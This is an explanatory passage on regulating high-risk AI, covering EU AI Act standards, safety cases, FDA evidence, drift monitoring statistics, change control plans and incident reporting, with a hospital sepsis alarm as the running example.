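In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, they missed the April 2025 deadline and an extended deadline of August 2025, and had finished one standard by the time of the update.

That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July and says it applies to providers in any sector. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a standard creates a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates that step to 14 October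 2026.

| Subject | Standard | AI Act article | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | In force as a harmonised standard |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Draft; consultation ran to 30 July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | 10 | Draft; consultation planned for September 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Draft; consultation ran to 20 August 2026 |
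| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development |
| Accuracy and robustness | Formerly prEN 18229-2 | 15 | Draft; comments closed in Serbia on 6 January 2026 |

The consultation dates come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026). The last row is the most important for the sepsis alarm and the hardest to trace. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025) describes part 2 of the series as covering accuracy and robustness. By July 2026, Luxembourg's list of major standards, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), used that number for a standard on transparency. The list included a draft on accuracy in computer vision but no general standard on accuracy and robustness. The general draft may be continuing under another number, but a developer looking for an agreed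 way to test an alarm's accuracy would not find one on the list.

EN 18286 does not fill this gap, because a provider that follows it can presume only that its procedures satisfy Article 17, not that its data satisfy Article 10 or that its accuracy satisfies Article 15. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the Omnibus allows this only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, including risk management, data and accuracy. EN 18286, the only finished standard, covers none of these requirements, so applying it is not enough to avoid the outside assessment.

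An existing certificate for the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 will not help either. Smith notes in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the EU's AI Office found the standard not fully aligned with the Act, so the European bodies wrote their own quality standard.

Even a complete set of standards would leave the hardest decision, how much risk to accept, to providers. The draft of prEN 18228, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has clauses on test plans, tests in real conditions and reporting. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Two sellers of sepsis alarms could both follow it while one accepts 60 missed cases a year and the other 100. A general standard could hardly specify a level, since no single number would suit both sepsis alarms and loan decisions. A standard for one kind of product could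 set a minimum, as some in medicine already do.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip its final vote if the consultation went well. Comments from the consultation would then go into the next version, so a standard could be published with a flaw that a hospital had reported in the draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this arrangement exceptional and temporary. The quality management standard did go through a formal vote. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards are made (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

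### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each step. It should show why the tests are enough, which a file of test reports alone does not do. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have written safety cases for decades.

For the sepsis alarm, the top claim might be that using it on adult wards is acceptably safe. The hospital would divide this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

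- The alarm catches at least 75% of cases among adult admissions. (Evidence: a test on 700 cases.)
- The tested patients resemble those on the wards. (Evidence: a comparison of ages, illnesses and blood analysers.)
- Nurses respond to alarms promptly. (Evidence: a pilot on two wards.)
- Nurses still check patients who have no alarm. (Evidence: records of routine checks before and during the pilot.)

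Writing the argument down shows where it is weak. If one ward has its own analyser, the second claim is false and the first claim no longer applies to that ward, no matter how many cases the hospital tested elsewhere.

AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021, adapts safety cases to machine learning. Its six stages cover the model's role in the larger system, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the part of the argument that the evidence supports. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020 for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, also requires a safety case. It has long lists of hazards and pitfalls that the developer must address or give reasons for setting aside, and it requires an independent assessment, but it sets no minimum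 score.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. People who have to argue that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. She would rather engineers try to show how a system could be unsafe.

The loss of a British military aircraft gives her argument some support. A Nimrod patrol plane caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed that a plane with a 30-year record was safe anyway. The review also found that the independent adviser appointed to check the work had failed to do so properly.

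Defenders of safety cases reply that an argument can be built around doubts. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein at Carnegie Mellon University described one way to do this, "eliminative argumentation", in 2015. Engineers list reasons why each claim might be false and gain confidence only as they rule these out. For the claim about similar patients, one doubt would be that some wards may measure blood differently, and someone would have to visit the wards to rule it out. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and rename them "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming at the outset that a system is safe.

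The reply seems right but incomplete, because the bias comes from who makes the argument and what they stand to gain. A provider that assesses its own credit model under Annex VI has the same motive to find that it passes, and shows less of its reasoning. But listing doubts helps only if the people listing them want to find problems. The Nimrod had both a written argument and a nominally independent adviser, so a hospital would do well to ask what faults the reviewer of its alarm has found and what the seller changed as a result.

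### The evidence behind medical AI devices

Several studies have examined what makers of AI medical devices had shown when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the devices. Makers bring most of these devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which often requires no clinical trial.

*How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu et al., 2021) reviewed the public summaries of 130 devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The makers tested 126 of them only on previously collected data. The summaries of 93 devices did not report a test at more than one site. Among the 71 devices whose summaries gave the size of the test, half were tested on 300 patients or fewer. If 5% of 300 patients had sepsis, a test would include 15 cases, and an estimated sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.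 Many makers avoid this problem by choosing test sets with a high share of sick patients, but such a set gives little information about how many false alarms a hospital will get.

Wu's team also trained models to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays from three American hospitals. The models did markedly worse outside the hospital that supplied their training data, a drop that a test at a single site would not have revealed.

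Larger reviews found similar gaps. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, 2024) found no published tests on patient data for 226 (43%) of 521 authorised devices, and randomised trials for only 22 (4%). Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA summaries of 691 devices cleared up to 2023. Of these summaries, 323 (47%) did not state the study design and 660 (96%) gave no patient demographics. Without them, a hospital cannot tell whether the test included people like its own patients.

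These figures cover only public evidence. A maker may have given the FDA results that it never published, so a missing report does not prove that nobody ran the test. Some devices also do not need a randomised trial. If a program measures tumour size, a test on old scans can show fairly well whether its measurements are right. But a sepsis alarm helps only if staff respond to it in time, and a test on old records cannot show whether they will.

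Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, the first AI tool for diagnosing sepsis that the FDA authorised, is an example of stronger evidence before release. Before it was authorised in April 2024, its developers tested it on 698 patients at hospitals whose data they had not used to build it, and found an AUROC of 0.81. Even if a third of those patients had sepsis, that would be about 230 cases, slightly fewer than the 246 needed to estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points.

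## Monitoring after release

After the sepsis alarm is released, someone has to keep checking that it catches about 80% of cases. The EU AI Act gives most of this work to the provider, American bank guidance gives it to the deployer, and NIST's framework leaves organisations to divide it among themselves.

### Who has to monitor

Post-market monitoring is the AI Act's term for a provider's planned collection and review of data on a system in use. The current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use. The data must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. The provider must also write a monitoring plan before release, as part of the technical file. A provider that already has such a plan under medical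 device law can add the AI elements to it.

The Act originally required the European Commission to set a binding template for these plans. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, so that providers can fit their monitoring to their own organisation. That deadline falls three months before the high-risk duties begin for providers of stand-alone systems.

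The hospital has a smaller role. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a deployer must monitor a system "on the basis of the instructions for use", inform the provider where relevant, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. How well the hospital monitors the system therefore depends partly on the provider's instructions. If they only require staff to check that the alarm is running, a hospital could follow them and never learn that the alarm had begun to miss cases.

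Article 26 will apply from the same dates as the other high-risk duties. Article 72 is in a different chapter, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists Article 72's obligations as in force since 2 August 2026. But lawmakers postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so for now Article 72 has little to apply to.

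The Federal Reserve's SR 26-2 calls for a bank to monitor its models, including those it buys. Ongoing monitoring checks whether a model performs as expected when products, clients or market conditions change. The guidance also calls for the bank to continue the outcomes analysis it began in validation, using thresholds it has set. How often a bank does this depends on the model's materiality and how quickly new data arrive. Both activities are called for even if a seller refuses to share its code or data.

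NIST's voluntary AI RMF covers monitoring in two of its functions. Under Measure, an organisation monitors a system's behaviour in use and tracks known risks over time, including those that are hard to measure. Under Manage, it carries out a monitoring plan that includes collecting reports from users and covers incidents and changes to the system.

None of these texts specifies how large a drop in accuracy an organisation must be able to detect, or how quickly. The hospital has to decide both, and its decision depends on what evidence it can get.

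### Checking the inputs

The easiest checks use only the readings that the alarm receives, so they can run on the day the patient arrives. A program can count missing readings, values in the wrong unit and late results. Hospitals have good reason to do this, because in Kopanitsa's study of four live systems, calibration worsened as more inputs were missing or late.

A program can also check whether today's patients resemble those in the test data. Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) for this. The hospital sorts patients into bands and compares each band's expected share e, from the test data, with its actual share a:

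PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Suppose that 20% of the patients in the test data were under 40, 30% were between 40 and 65, and 50% were over 65. On the wards, the shares are now 30%, 30% and 40%. The first band adds 0.1 × ln(1.5), or 0.041, the second adds nothing, and the third adds −0.1 × ln(0.8), or 0.022. The index is 0.063, which is below the usual alert level of 0.1. A rise in one band cannot cancel out a fall in another, because the change in a band's share always has the same sign as the logarithm of the new share divided by the old one.

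The index also picks up chance differences. If nothing has changed and the test data are plentiful, it averages roughly

(number of bands − 1) ÷ number of new patients

When nothing has changed, the expected index is 0.004 with three bands and the hospital's 500 admissions a month. With ten bands and 100 patients, it is 0.09, almost at the alert level. The hospital admits about 16 patients a day, so a daily index would be useless.

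Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured how often this causes false alarms. He drew daily samples for 30 days from a set of US census records, so there was no drift, and checked 14 variables using ten bands and an alert level of 0.2. With 100 people a day, the index raised an alarm on 29 of the 30 days. With 200 a day, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 or more it raised none.

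A two-sample test takes sample size into account. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, finds the largest gap D between the cumulative distributions of the old and new readings. With n old and m new patients, it reports a difference at the 5% level if

D > 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m)

If the hospital compares a month's 500 admissions with the previous year's 6,000, the limit is about 6 percentage points. In the age example, the share of patients aged 65 or under rose by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, so the test would flag a change that the index did not. Neither result shows whether the change matters. If a hospital chain compared two groups of 50,000 patients, the test would flag a gap of less than one point.

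Other methods analyze all the readings together. One trains a second model to distinguish old patients from new ones, and reports drift if it does clearly better than guessing. Singh compared several methods after gradually shifting people's ages by up to 20 years. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the shift on up to 90% of days and the second-model method on up to 46%, while the popular maximum mean discrepancy method detected almost nothing at its default settings. In his tests without drift, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30 for most sample sizes. A 5% test on a single variable should raise one on about 1.5 days in 30, so his set-up was probably stricter than he describes, and these false alarm rates may be too low.

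### Why input checks miss concept drift

All these methods use only the readings, so they cannot detect a change that affects only how likely patients with given readings are to develop sepsis. Suppose that, after a change in treatment, 120 of the 240 patients whom the alarm would have caught no longer develop sepsis, and 120 patients with ordinary readings now do. The 6,000 sets of readings are unchanged, so the index is zero for every reading. The alarm still goes off 810 times a year, but it catches 120 cases instead of 240.

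Concept drift usually changes the inputs too, but the change can be tiny. If the new drug that hides the usual signs of sepsis moves 60 patients, 1% of admissions, from a "high temperature" band that held 10% of patients to a "normal" band that held 90%, the index is about 0.001, a hundredth of the alert level and less than chance alone would produce in a typical month.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, found the same blind spot in simulations. They built an artificial copy of a survey on mental health in technology companies, including estimates of how some answers influence others. They then gradually weakened or strengthened chosen relationships to see when a model's performance fell below a limit. This exposed weaknesses that standard statistical monitors missed. A hospital could use the same approach before release, by weakening the link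 between sepsis and temperature in simulated patients until the alarm's sensitivity fell too low. It would then know which changes in treatment its staff should report. The method depends on the copy having the right causes and effects, and Lafrance and colleagues assume, among other things, that no important cause is missing from the data.

### Estimating accuracy without diagnoses

Some methods estimate the alarm's current accuracy before anyone has confirmed new patients' diagnoses. Importance weighting, one of the methods that *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes, uses data from past patients whose diagnoses are known and gives more weight to those who resemble the new patients.

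In the earlier example, the alarm caught 180 of 200 sepsis cases among patients over 65 and 60 of 100 among younger ones. The share of admissions aged 65 or under has now risen from 50% to 60%, so each younger case gets a weight of 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and each older case a weight of 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8:

estimated sensitivity = (0.8 × 180 + 1.2 × 60) ÷ (0.8 × 200 + 1.2 × 100) = 216 ÷ 280 = 77%

The fall from 80% to 77% is more useful to report than the stability index of 0.063 for the same change, because a doctor can judge how much it matters. The hospital might well decide that the fall needs no action.

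Other methods use the model's own confidence. If the alarm's probabilities are well calibrated, adding them up for a month's 67 flagged patients gives an estimate of how many have sepsis, normally about 20. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) describes a variant that uses a cut-off. The alarm misclassified 10.5% of patients in testing, so the hospital would find the confidence level below which 10.5% of the test patients fell. If 15% of this month's patients fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. Still other methods train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of error.

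Importance weighting assumes that patients with the same readings have the same risk of sepsis as before, an assumption that *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes is common among such methods. After the change in treatment that halved the number of cases the alarm caught, the estimate would still be 80%. These methods are good for judging whether a known change in the patients is serious. But a steady estimate is not evidence that there has been no concept drift, and a hospital that labeled it "current accuracy" on a dashboard would mislead its staff.

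### Comparing alarms with diagnoses

To detect the new drug's effect, then, the hospital needs final diagnoses, and how long that takes depends mostly on the number of sepsis cases. Let p₀ be the normal sensitivity and p₁ the reduced one that the hospital wants to detect. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alert and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. The number of confirmed sepsis cases it needs is approximately

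n = [1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₀ − p₁)²

To detect a fall from 80% to 60%, the hospital would need (0.658 + 0.412)² ÷ 0.04, or 29 cases. It would act if the alarm missed ten or more of them. At 25 cases a month, collecting 29 would take five weeks.

| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | Time at 25 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 29 | 5 weeks |
| 80% to 70% | 109 | 4 months |
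| 80% to 75% | 419 | 17 months |

Halving the size of the fall roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it. A slow decline could therefore continue for more than a year before a hospital could confirm it, and a hospital that deleted its logs after the AI Act's minimum of six months could not check when the decline began. Detecting a fall within a small group also takes longer. A fall from 60% to 40% among patients aged 65 or under would take 38 cases, or about four and a half months, to detect.

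The hospital also has to wait for the diagnoses. If doctors take three weeks to confirm them, the five weeks become eight, and the alarm will have missed about nine more patients than usual by then. Banks wait far longer, because a model that predicts whether a borrower will default within a year can't be fully checked until a year after the loan was made. The bank can watch for early missed payments in the meantime, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

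Finding the missed cases is the hardest part. The alarm does not sound for 5,190 patients a year, of whom 60 have sepsis, so a doctor who checked 100 of those records at random would find about one case. Most hospitals would have to search all the records with a computerised definition of sepsis and ask doctors to confirm the results. Checking only the patients who had an alarm is much easier and shows how many alarms were right, but it cannot find missed cases.

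The baseline is also uncertain. The 80% came from a test, and if the hospital confirmed it in a silent trial with 75 cases, the true figure on its wards could be between 71% and 89%. A later result of 72% might be a decline or the alarm's normal performance. Timely treatment also lowers measured sensitivity, so a hospital should take its baseline partly from the first months of live use, or count missed cases, as in its risk register entry.

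### Repeated tests and false alerts

A 5% chance of a false alert applies to every test, so the risk grows with the number of tests. If the hospital tests the alarm's sensitivity once a month, the chance of at least one false alert in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. If it tests 20 measures every month, it should expect 12 false alerts a year. Staff who investigate a few of these and find nothing will probably stop looking.

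The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 12 monthly tests, each would have a false alert rate of about 0.4%, and the chance of any false alert in the year would be about 5%. The corrected test is slower because it needs 54 cases, or about nine weeks of data, instead of 29. Singh reports that the correction sharply reduced false alarms in his experiment, but his detailed results are identical with and without it, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction works.

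Factories have used another method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, since the 1950s. It updates a running score after every case instead of waiting for the end of the month. For the alarm, the hospital would add ln(0.4 ÷ 0.2), or 0.69, for each missed case and subtract 0.29 for each one caught, never letting the score fall below zero. If sensitivity is still 80%, the score tends to fall by an average of about 0.09 a case and stays near zero. If sensitivity is 60%, it rises by an average of about 0.10 a case until it passes a limit. A higher limit means fewer false alerts but slower detection of a real drop in sensitivity. The hospital can choose the limit by simulating both situations.

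Researchers have compared many automatic detectors of this kind, with results that should make a buyer cautious. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, tested ten of them, including CUSUM, on 16 streams of data. Most detectors did worse on gradual drift than on sudden drift, and a good overall score could hide a poor result for delay or false alarms. The score multiplied three numbers:

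score = share of drifts detected × (1 − share of alarms that were false) × (1 − delay as a share of the time allowed)

If a detector found 80% of drifts, a quarter of its alarms were false, and it took half of the allowed time, its score would be 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.3.

The results also depended heavily on which model's errors the detector monitored. On one artificial stream, the detector DDM averaged 238,456 cases between false alarms when it monitored one simple model and 1,408 when it monitored another. A seller's advertised false alarm rate may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with a different model.

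*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets, which the researchers shuffled to remove any existing drift before introducing drift at known points. Three detectors, SEED, STEPD and ABCD, were consistently the best. Tuning the detectors on other datasets improved them significantly over their default settings, so a detector that a hospital installs without tuning may perform much worse than it could. Shuffling also removed seasonal patterns, so a detector that did well in these tests might raise an alarm every winter in a hospital.

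The detectors in Iovine and colleagues' benchmark also received the correct answer immediately after each prediction. A hospital that waits three weeks for a diagnosis would have to add three weeks to every detection delay. With 25 cases a month, it has far too little data for methods that need hundreds or thousands of cases. For this hospital, a monthly count of missed cases or a CUSUM is probably as good as anything more elaborate.

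### What practitioners told NIST

People who monitor AI systems report much the same difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts monitoring into six categories.

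| Category | What it covers | Example for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Share of sepsis cases caught |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Hours a month without alerts |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | How soon nurses respond |
| Security | Weakness to attack and misuse | Attempts to alter readings |
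| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether logs go back six months |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Sepsis deaths across all hospitals with the alarm |

The first category covers failures in accuracy and reliability. Here participants seemed more worried about how to measure than about what to measure. They asked how to set a performance baseline, and how far a system may depart from it before someone has to act. They also lacked good ground truth. One paper in the review described correct answers after release as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Several participants found drift hard to detect, and one asked how to tell when a model has become stale. Others pointed out that some problems show up only in records covering a long period, which someone has to pay to keep.

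Participants also lacked the trusted standards they wanted for monitoring methods. A general standard could not easily set an alert level, because the right level depends on the harm. For the sepsis alarm, the hospital can work backwards from its risk register. A fall to 60% causes five extra missed cases a month. If the hospital will tolerate no more than ten in total, it has two months to notice and repair the fault, so a quarterly review would be too infrequent.

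The NIST report shows that experts regard baselines, ground truth and drift as unsolved problems, but it does not measure how often hospitals or banks fail to solve them. It concentrates on generative AI, where a correct answer is often harder to define than a diagnosis of sepsis. At the largest workshop, 84 of the 157 participants described themselves as academic researchers and about 42 as deployers or distributors, though people could choose more than one role. According to NIST's *New Report*, the agency was still considering how best to help.

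Some evidence suggests that formal monitoring plans are rare in medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review that found plans for surveillance after release for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA. Hospitals may be monitoring some of the other tools without a formal plan. The paper describes existing monitoring as often "manual, sporadic, and reactive" and argues for methods that have known error rates and need few confirmed diagnoses. For the sepsis alarm, that could mean checking the diagnosis for every suspected missed case but for only a random quarter of the alarms.

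### Who should do the work and who should pay

Even a modest programme takes up doctors' time. Each month, the hospital would have to review about 67 patients with an alarm and at least five whom the alarm missed. At 20 minutes each, that is 24 hours. If the hospital had 40 models needing similar checks, the reviews would occupy six doctors full-time. Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned the cost of thorough monitoring and the difficulty of hiring people who can do it. One said that customers had no incentive to pay for monitoring as an extra feature.

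A provider can argue that the hospital should do most of the monitoring. Only the hospital has the final diagnoses and knows when it has replaced a blood analyser or started using a new drug. Privacy law may also prevent it from sending patients' records to the provider. A provider that had to answer for performance on wards it cannot observe would raise its prices or turn away small hospitals. SR 26-2 similarly expects banks to monitor the models they buy.

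The hospital can reply that it bought a working alarm and lacks the statisticians and the access to the model needed to diagnose a fault. The provider also has far more data. If 20 hospitals of the same size used the alarm, they would have 500 sepsis cases a month between them. A fall from 80% to 60% at all 20 would show up within two days of confirmed cases instead of five weeks, and a fall to 75% would show up within a month instead of 17 months.

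However, pooling works only for faults that the hospitals share. If sensitivity fell to 60% at one of the 20 hospitals, the average would fall from 80% to 79%, and detecting that would take about 10,000 cases, or 20 months. That hospital could detect the drop from its own records in five weeks. Because neither the provider nor the hospital can detect both kinds of fault well, the provider should look for faults in the model itself and each hospital should look for faults that arise on its own wards.

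The provider's share of the cost will mostly reach hospitals through the price, so who does the monitoring matters more than who pays for it. The stronger reason to put a legal duty on the provider is that it has a motive not to look for a decline in the model's performance. If it finds one, it may have to repair the model and warn its customers, and it may lose sales. Participants told Rao and colleagues that organisations lack incentives to report incidents and that much of the relevant information is proprietary. A hospital has more reason to look, because the missed patients are its own, but a small hospital with five sepsis cases a month would need six months to collect 29 cases.

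The AI Act divides the work in roughly this way. Article 72 requires the provider to analyse performance data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires deployers to inform the provider only "where relevant". But neither article clearly obliges the hospital to send its monthly results, which the provider needs to calculate the alarm's sensitivity. A simple contract term could require this. Each month, every hospital would send its numbers of admissions, alarms, correct alarms and missed cases, along with the definition of sepsis it used. The provider would return the pooled results and tell any hospital if its figures differed from the rest. These four totals contain no patient records, so privacy would rarely be a good reason to refuse.

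## Updates, incident reports and withdrawal

Suppose the hospital's monthly count of missed sepsis cases reaches nine, the trigger in its risk register. The doctor who owns the risk finds that most of the missed patients take the new anti-inflammatory drug. Of the 300 patients who develop sepsis in a year, 75 take the drug, and the alarm catches none of them. It still catches 180 of the other 225, or 80%, so its overall sensitivity is 60%. The doctor can respond in several ways, which differ in how quickly they work and how much new testing they need.

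| Response | Effect in this case | Nearest term in SR 26-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict use | Nurses check patients on the drug by hand, and the alarm covers everyone else | Limits on model use |
| Add a manual rule | Nurses get an alert for any patient on the drug with a high lactate level, whatever the model's score | Overlay |
| Move the threshold | The alarm catches more of the other patients | Adjustment |
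| Recalibrate | The displayed risks become correct on average, but patients stay in the same order | Recalibration |
| Retrain | The model may learn to recognise sepsis in patients on the drug | Redevelopment |
| Return to the earlier version | None, because that version has the same weakness | No equivalent |
| Switch the alarm off | The hospital loses 180 detections a year | No equivalent |

Under the Federal Reserve's SR 26-2, a model that no longer performs as expected may need an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment, depending on the bank's own policy. The guidance does not define these terms. Bankers generally use "overlay" for a manual correction to a model's output, such as adding one percentage point to every predicted default rate in a recession. A bank can apply an overlay to a model it bought, because the correction does not require the seller's code.

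Restricting use is the best first step for the sepsis alarm. It takes effect the same day, leaves the model unchanged and loses no detections, because the alarm was catching no cases among the excluded patients. Lowering the threshold would help much less. Even if the alarm then caught all 225 cases among the other patients, the total would still be below the original 240, and there would be far more false alarms.

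Returning to an earlier version helps when an update caused the fault, for example by misreading a unit of measurement. The hospital can do this only if the supplier announces its updates and keeps the old version working. Switching the alarm off is harder to justify, because even at 60% sensitivity it catches 15 cases a month. Switching it off would make sense if nurses had come to treat a silent alarm as proof that a patient was safe. But nurses who have relied on an alarm for years may be out of practice at finding sepsis without it, so a hospital that plans to fall back on them has to keep them doing routine checks.

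### Why a retrained model needs new tests

Retraining could solve the problem properly, but it produces a model that nobody has validated. Suppose the new version catches 68 of the 75 patients on the drug and 172 of the other 225. Its overall sensitivity is back at 80%, but it misses eight more of the other patients each year than the old version did, which a test reporting only overall sensitivity would not show.

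A thorough test would take too long if the hospital did it alone. The hospital would need about 700 sepsis cases, or 28 months of admissions, to show with reasonable confidence that sensitivity is above 75%. If the faulty version stayed in use that long with no other safeguard, it would miss 140 more patients than the alarm originally would have. Testing on old records would be quicker, but none of the patients in them were on the drug. In six months, the hospital would see about 37 sepsis patients who take it. If half of them went into the training data, the 18 or so left for testing would give a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

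### The FDA's change control plans

The maker of a medical device usually has to submit it to the FDA again before making a significant change. Congress created an exception in December 2022. A maker can now describe future changes in its application, in a "predetermined change control plan", and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

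- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their likely effects

Once the FDA has authorised the device and its plan, the maker can release any change the plan covers without a new application. If a new version fails the plan's tests, the maker cannot use the plan to release it. Changes outside the plan go through the usual process. The guidance applies to all three main routes to the US market, including 510(k), the equivalence route that most AI devices take. An earlier version, from December 2024, had already extended the guidance from machine learning to all AI (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*).

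The FDA therefore reviews the test method once and does not have to approve the results before each update. For the sepsis alarm, the method would have to detect when retraining had made the model worse for some patients.

### Substantial modification under the AI Act

In the EU, by contrast, Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, even if only its current user will keep using it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026) gives the definition of this term, which covers a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

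A provider can therefore avoid a second assessment by planning its updates before the first one. Under Article 43, this includes updates to systems that continue to learn in use, as long as the technical file describes the changes. This resembles an American change control plan, except that an outsider does not always read the plan. A notified body would see the plan for the sepsis alarm, but the seller of a consumer credit model assesses its own product. The seller could write a broad plan, approve it and then retrain the model for years without anyone else reviewing the plan.

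The definition also leaves unclear whether an improvement, such as retraining that raises the alarm's sensitivity from 80% to 82%, "affects" compliance with the Act's accuracy requirement. A cautious provider would avoid the question by including retraining in its plan.

The plan also matters to hospitals because, under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. The original provider must then supply documents, information about known weaknesses and technical access. A hospital that retrained the alarm on its own patients could become a provider in this way, even though the Epic studies suggest that fitting a model to local patients can be worthwhile. If the original provider's plan includes local fitting, the hospital can do it without becoming a provider.

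### A change plan for the sepsis alarm

The plan below would suit either system. It assumes that the provider supplies 20 hospitals of the same size, which together have 500 sepsis cases a month, and that the drug is equally common at all of them.

| Part of the plan | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes allowed | Retraining on recent records; a new threshold; adding patients' current medicines as an input |
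| Changes that need a new review | Use on children; advice on treatment; a different type of model |
| Test data | 1,000 recent sepsis cases and 19,000 other patients, none of them in the training data |
| Sensitivity | At least 780 of the 1,000 cases caught |
| False alarms | No more than 2,000 among the 19,000 other patients |
| Patients aged 65 or under | At least 185 of about 333 cases caught |
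| Group that prompted the change | At least 75% of cases caught |
| Local check | One silent month at each hospital, with fewer than nine cases missed |
| Failed tests | Provider records each one and returns to the regulator after two |
| Fallback | Old version stays ready for three months |

A version with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch at least 780 of the 1,000 cases about 95% of the time, while one with 75% would do so less than 2% of the time. A version that performed as well as the original alarm and also had 80% sensitivity among patients on the drug would pass all four pooled tests nearly 90% of the time. The local check is weaker because it uses only 25 cases. Like the trigger in the risk register, it would detect a fall in sensitivity to 60% only about 73% of the time.

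The limit on failed tests matters because repeated testing makes it more likely that an inadequate version will pass by chance. If a provider tested ten versions with 75% sensitivity, each on new data, there would be about a 15% chance that at least one passed. The pass marks are fixed numbers because small declines could otherwise add up. If each version only had to come within two percentage points of the last, five updates could lower the sensitivity from 80% to 70% without failing a test.

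The plan's impact assessment should also cover how the alarm affects its own training data, so the provider would need records of which patients had an alarm and what treatment followed.

Even with the plan, the repair would take nearly four months: two months to collect the test cases, three weeks for doctors to confirm the diagnoses, and one month for the local check. Nurses would have to keep manually checking patients on the drug throughout.

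### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to report any "serious incident" to the authorities, meaning an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms below. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. The table gives the deadlines, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

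| Harm | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 if the breach is widespread |

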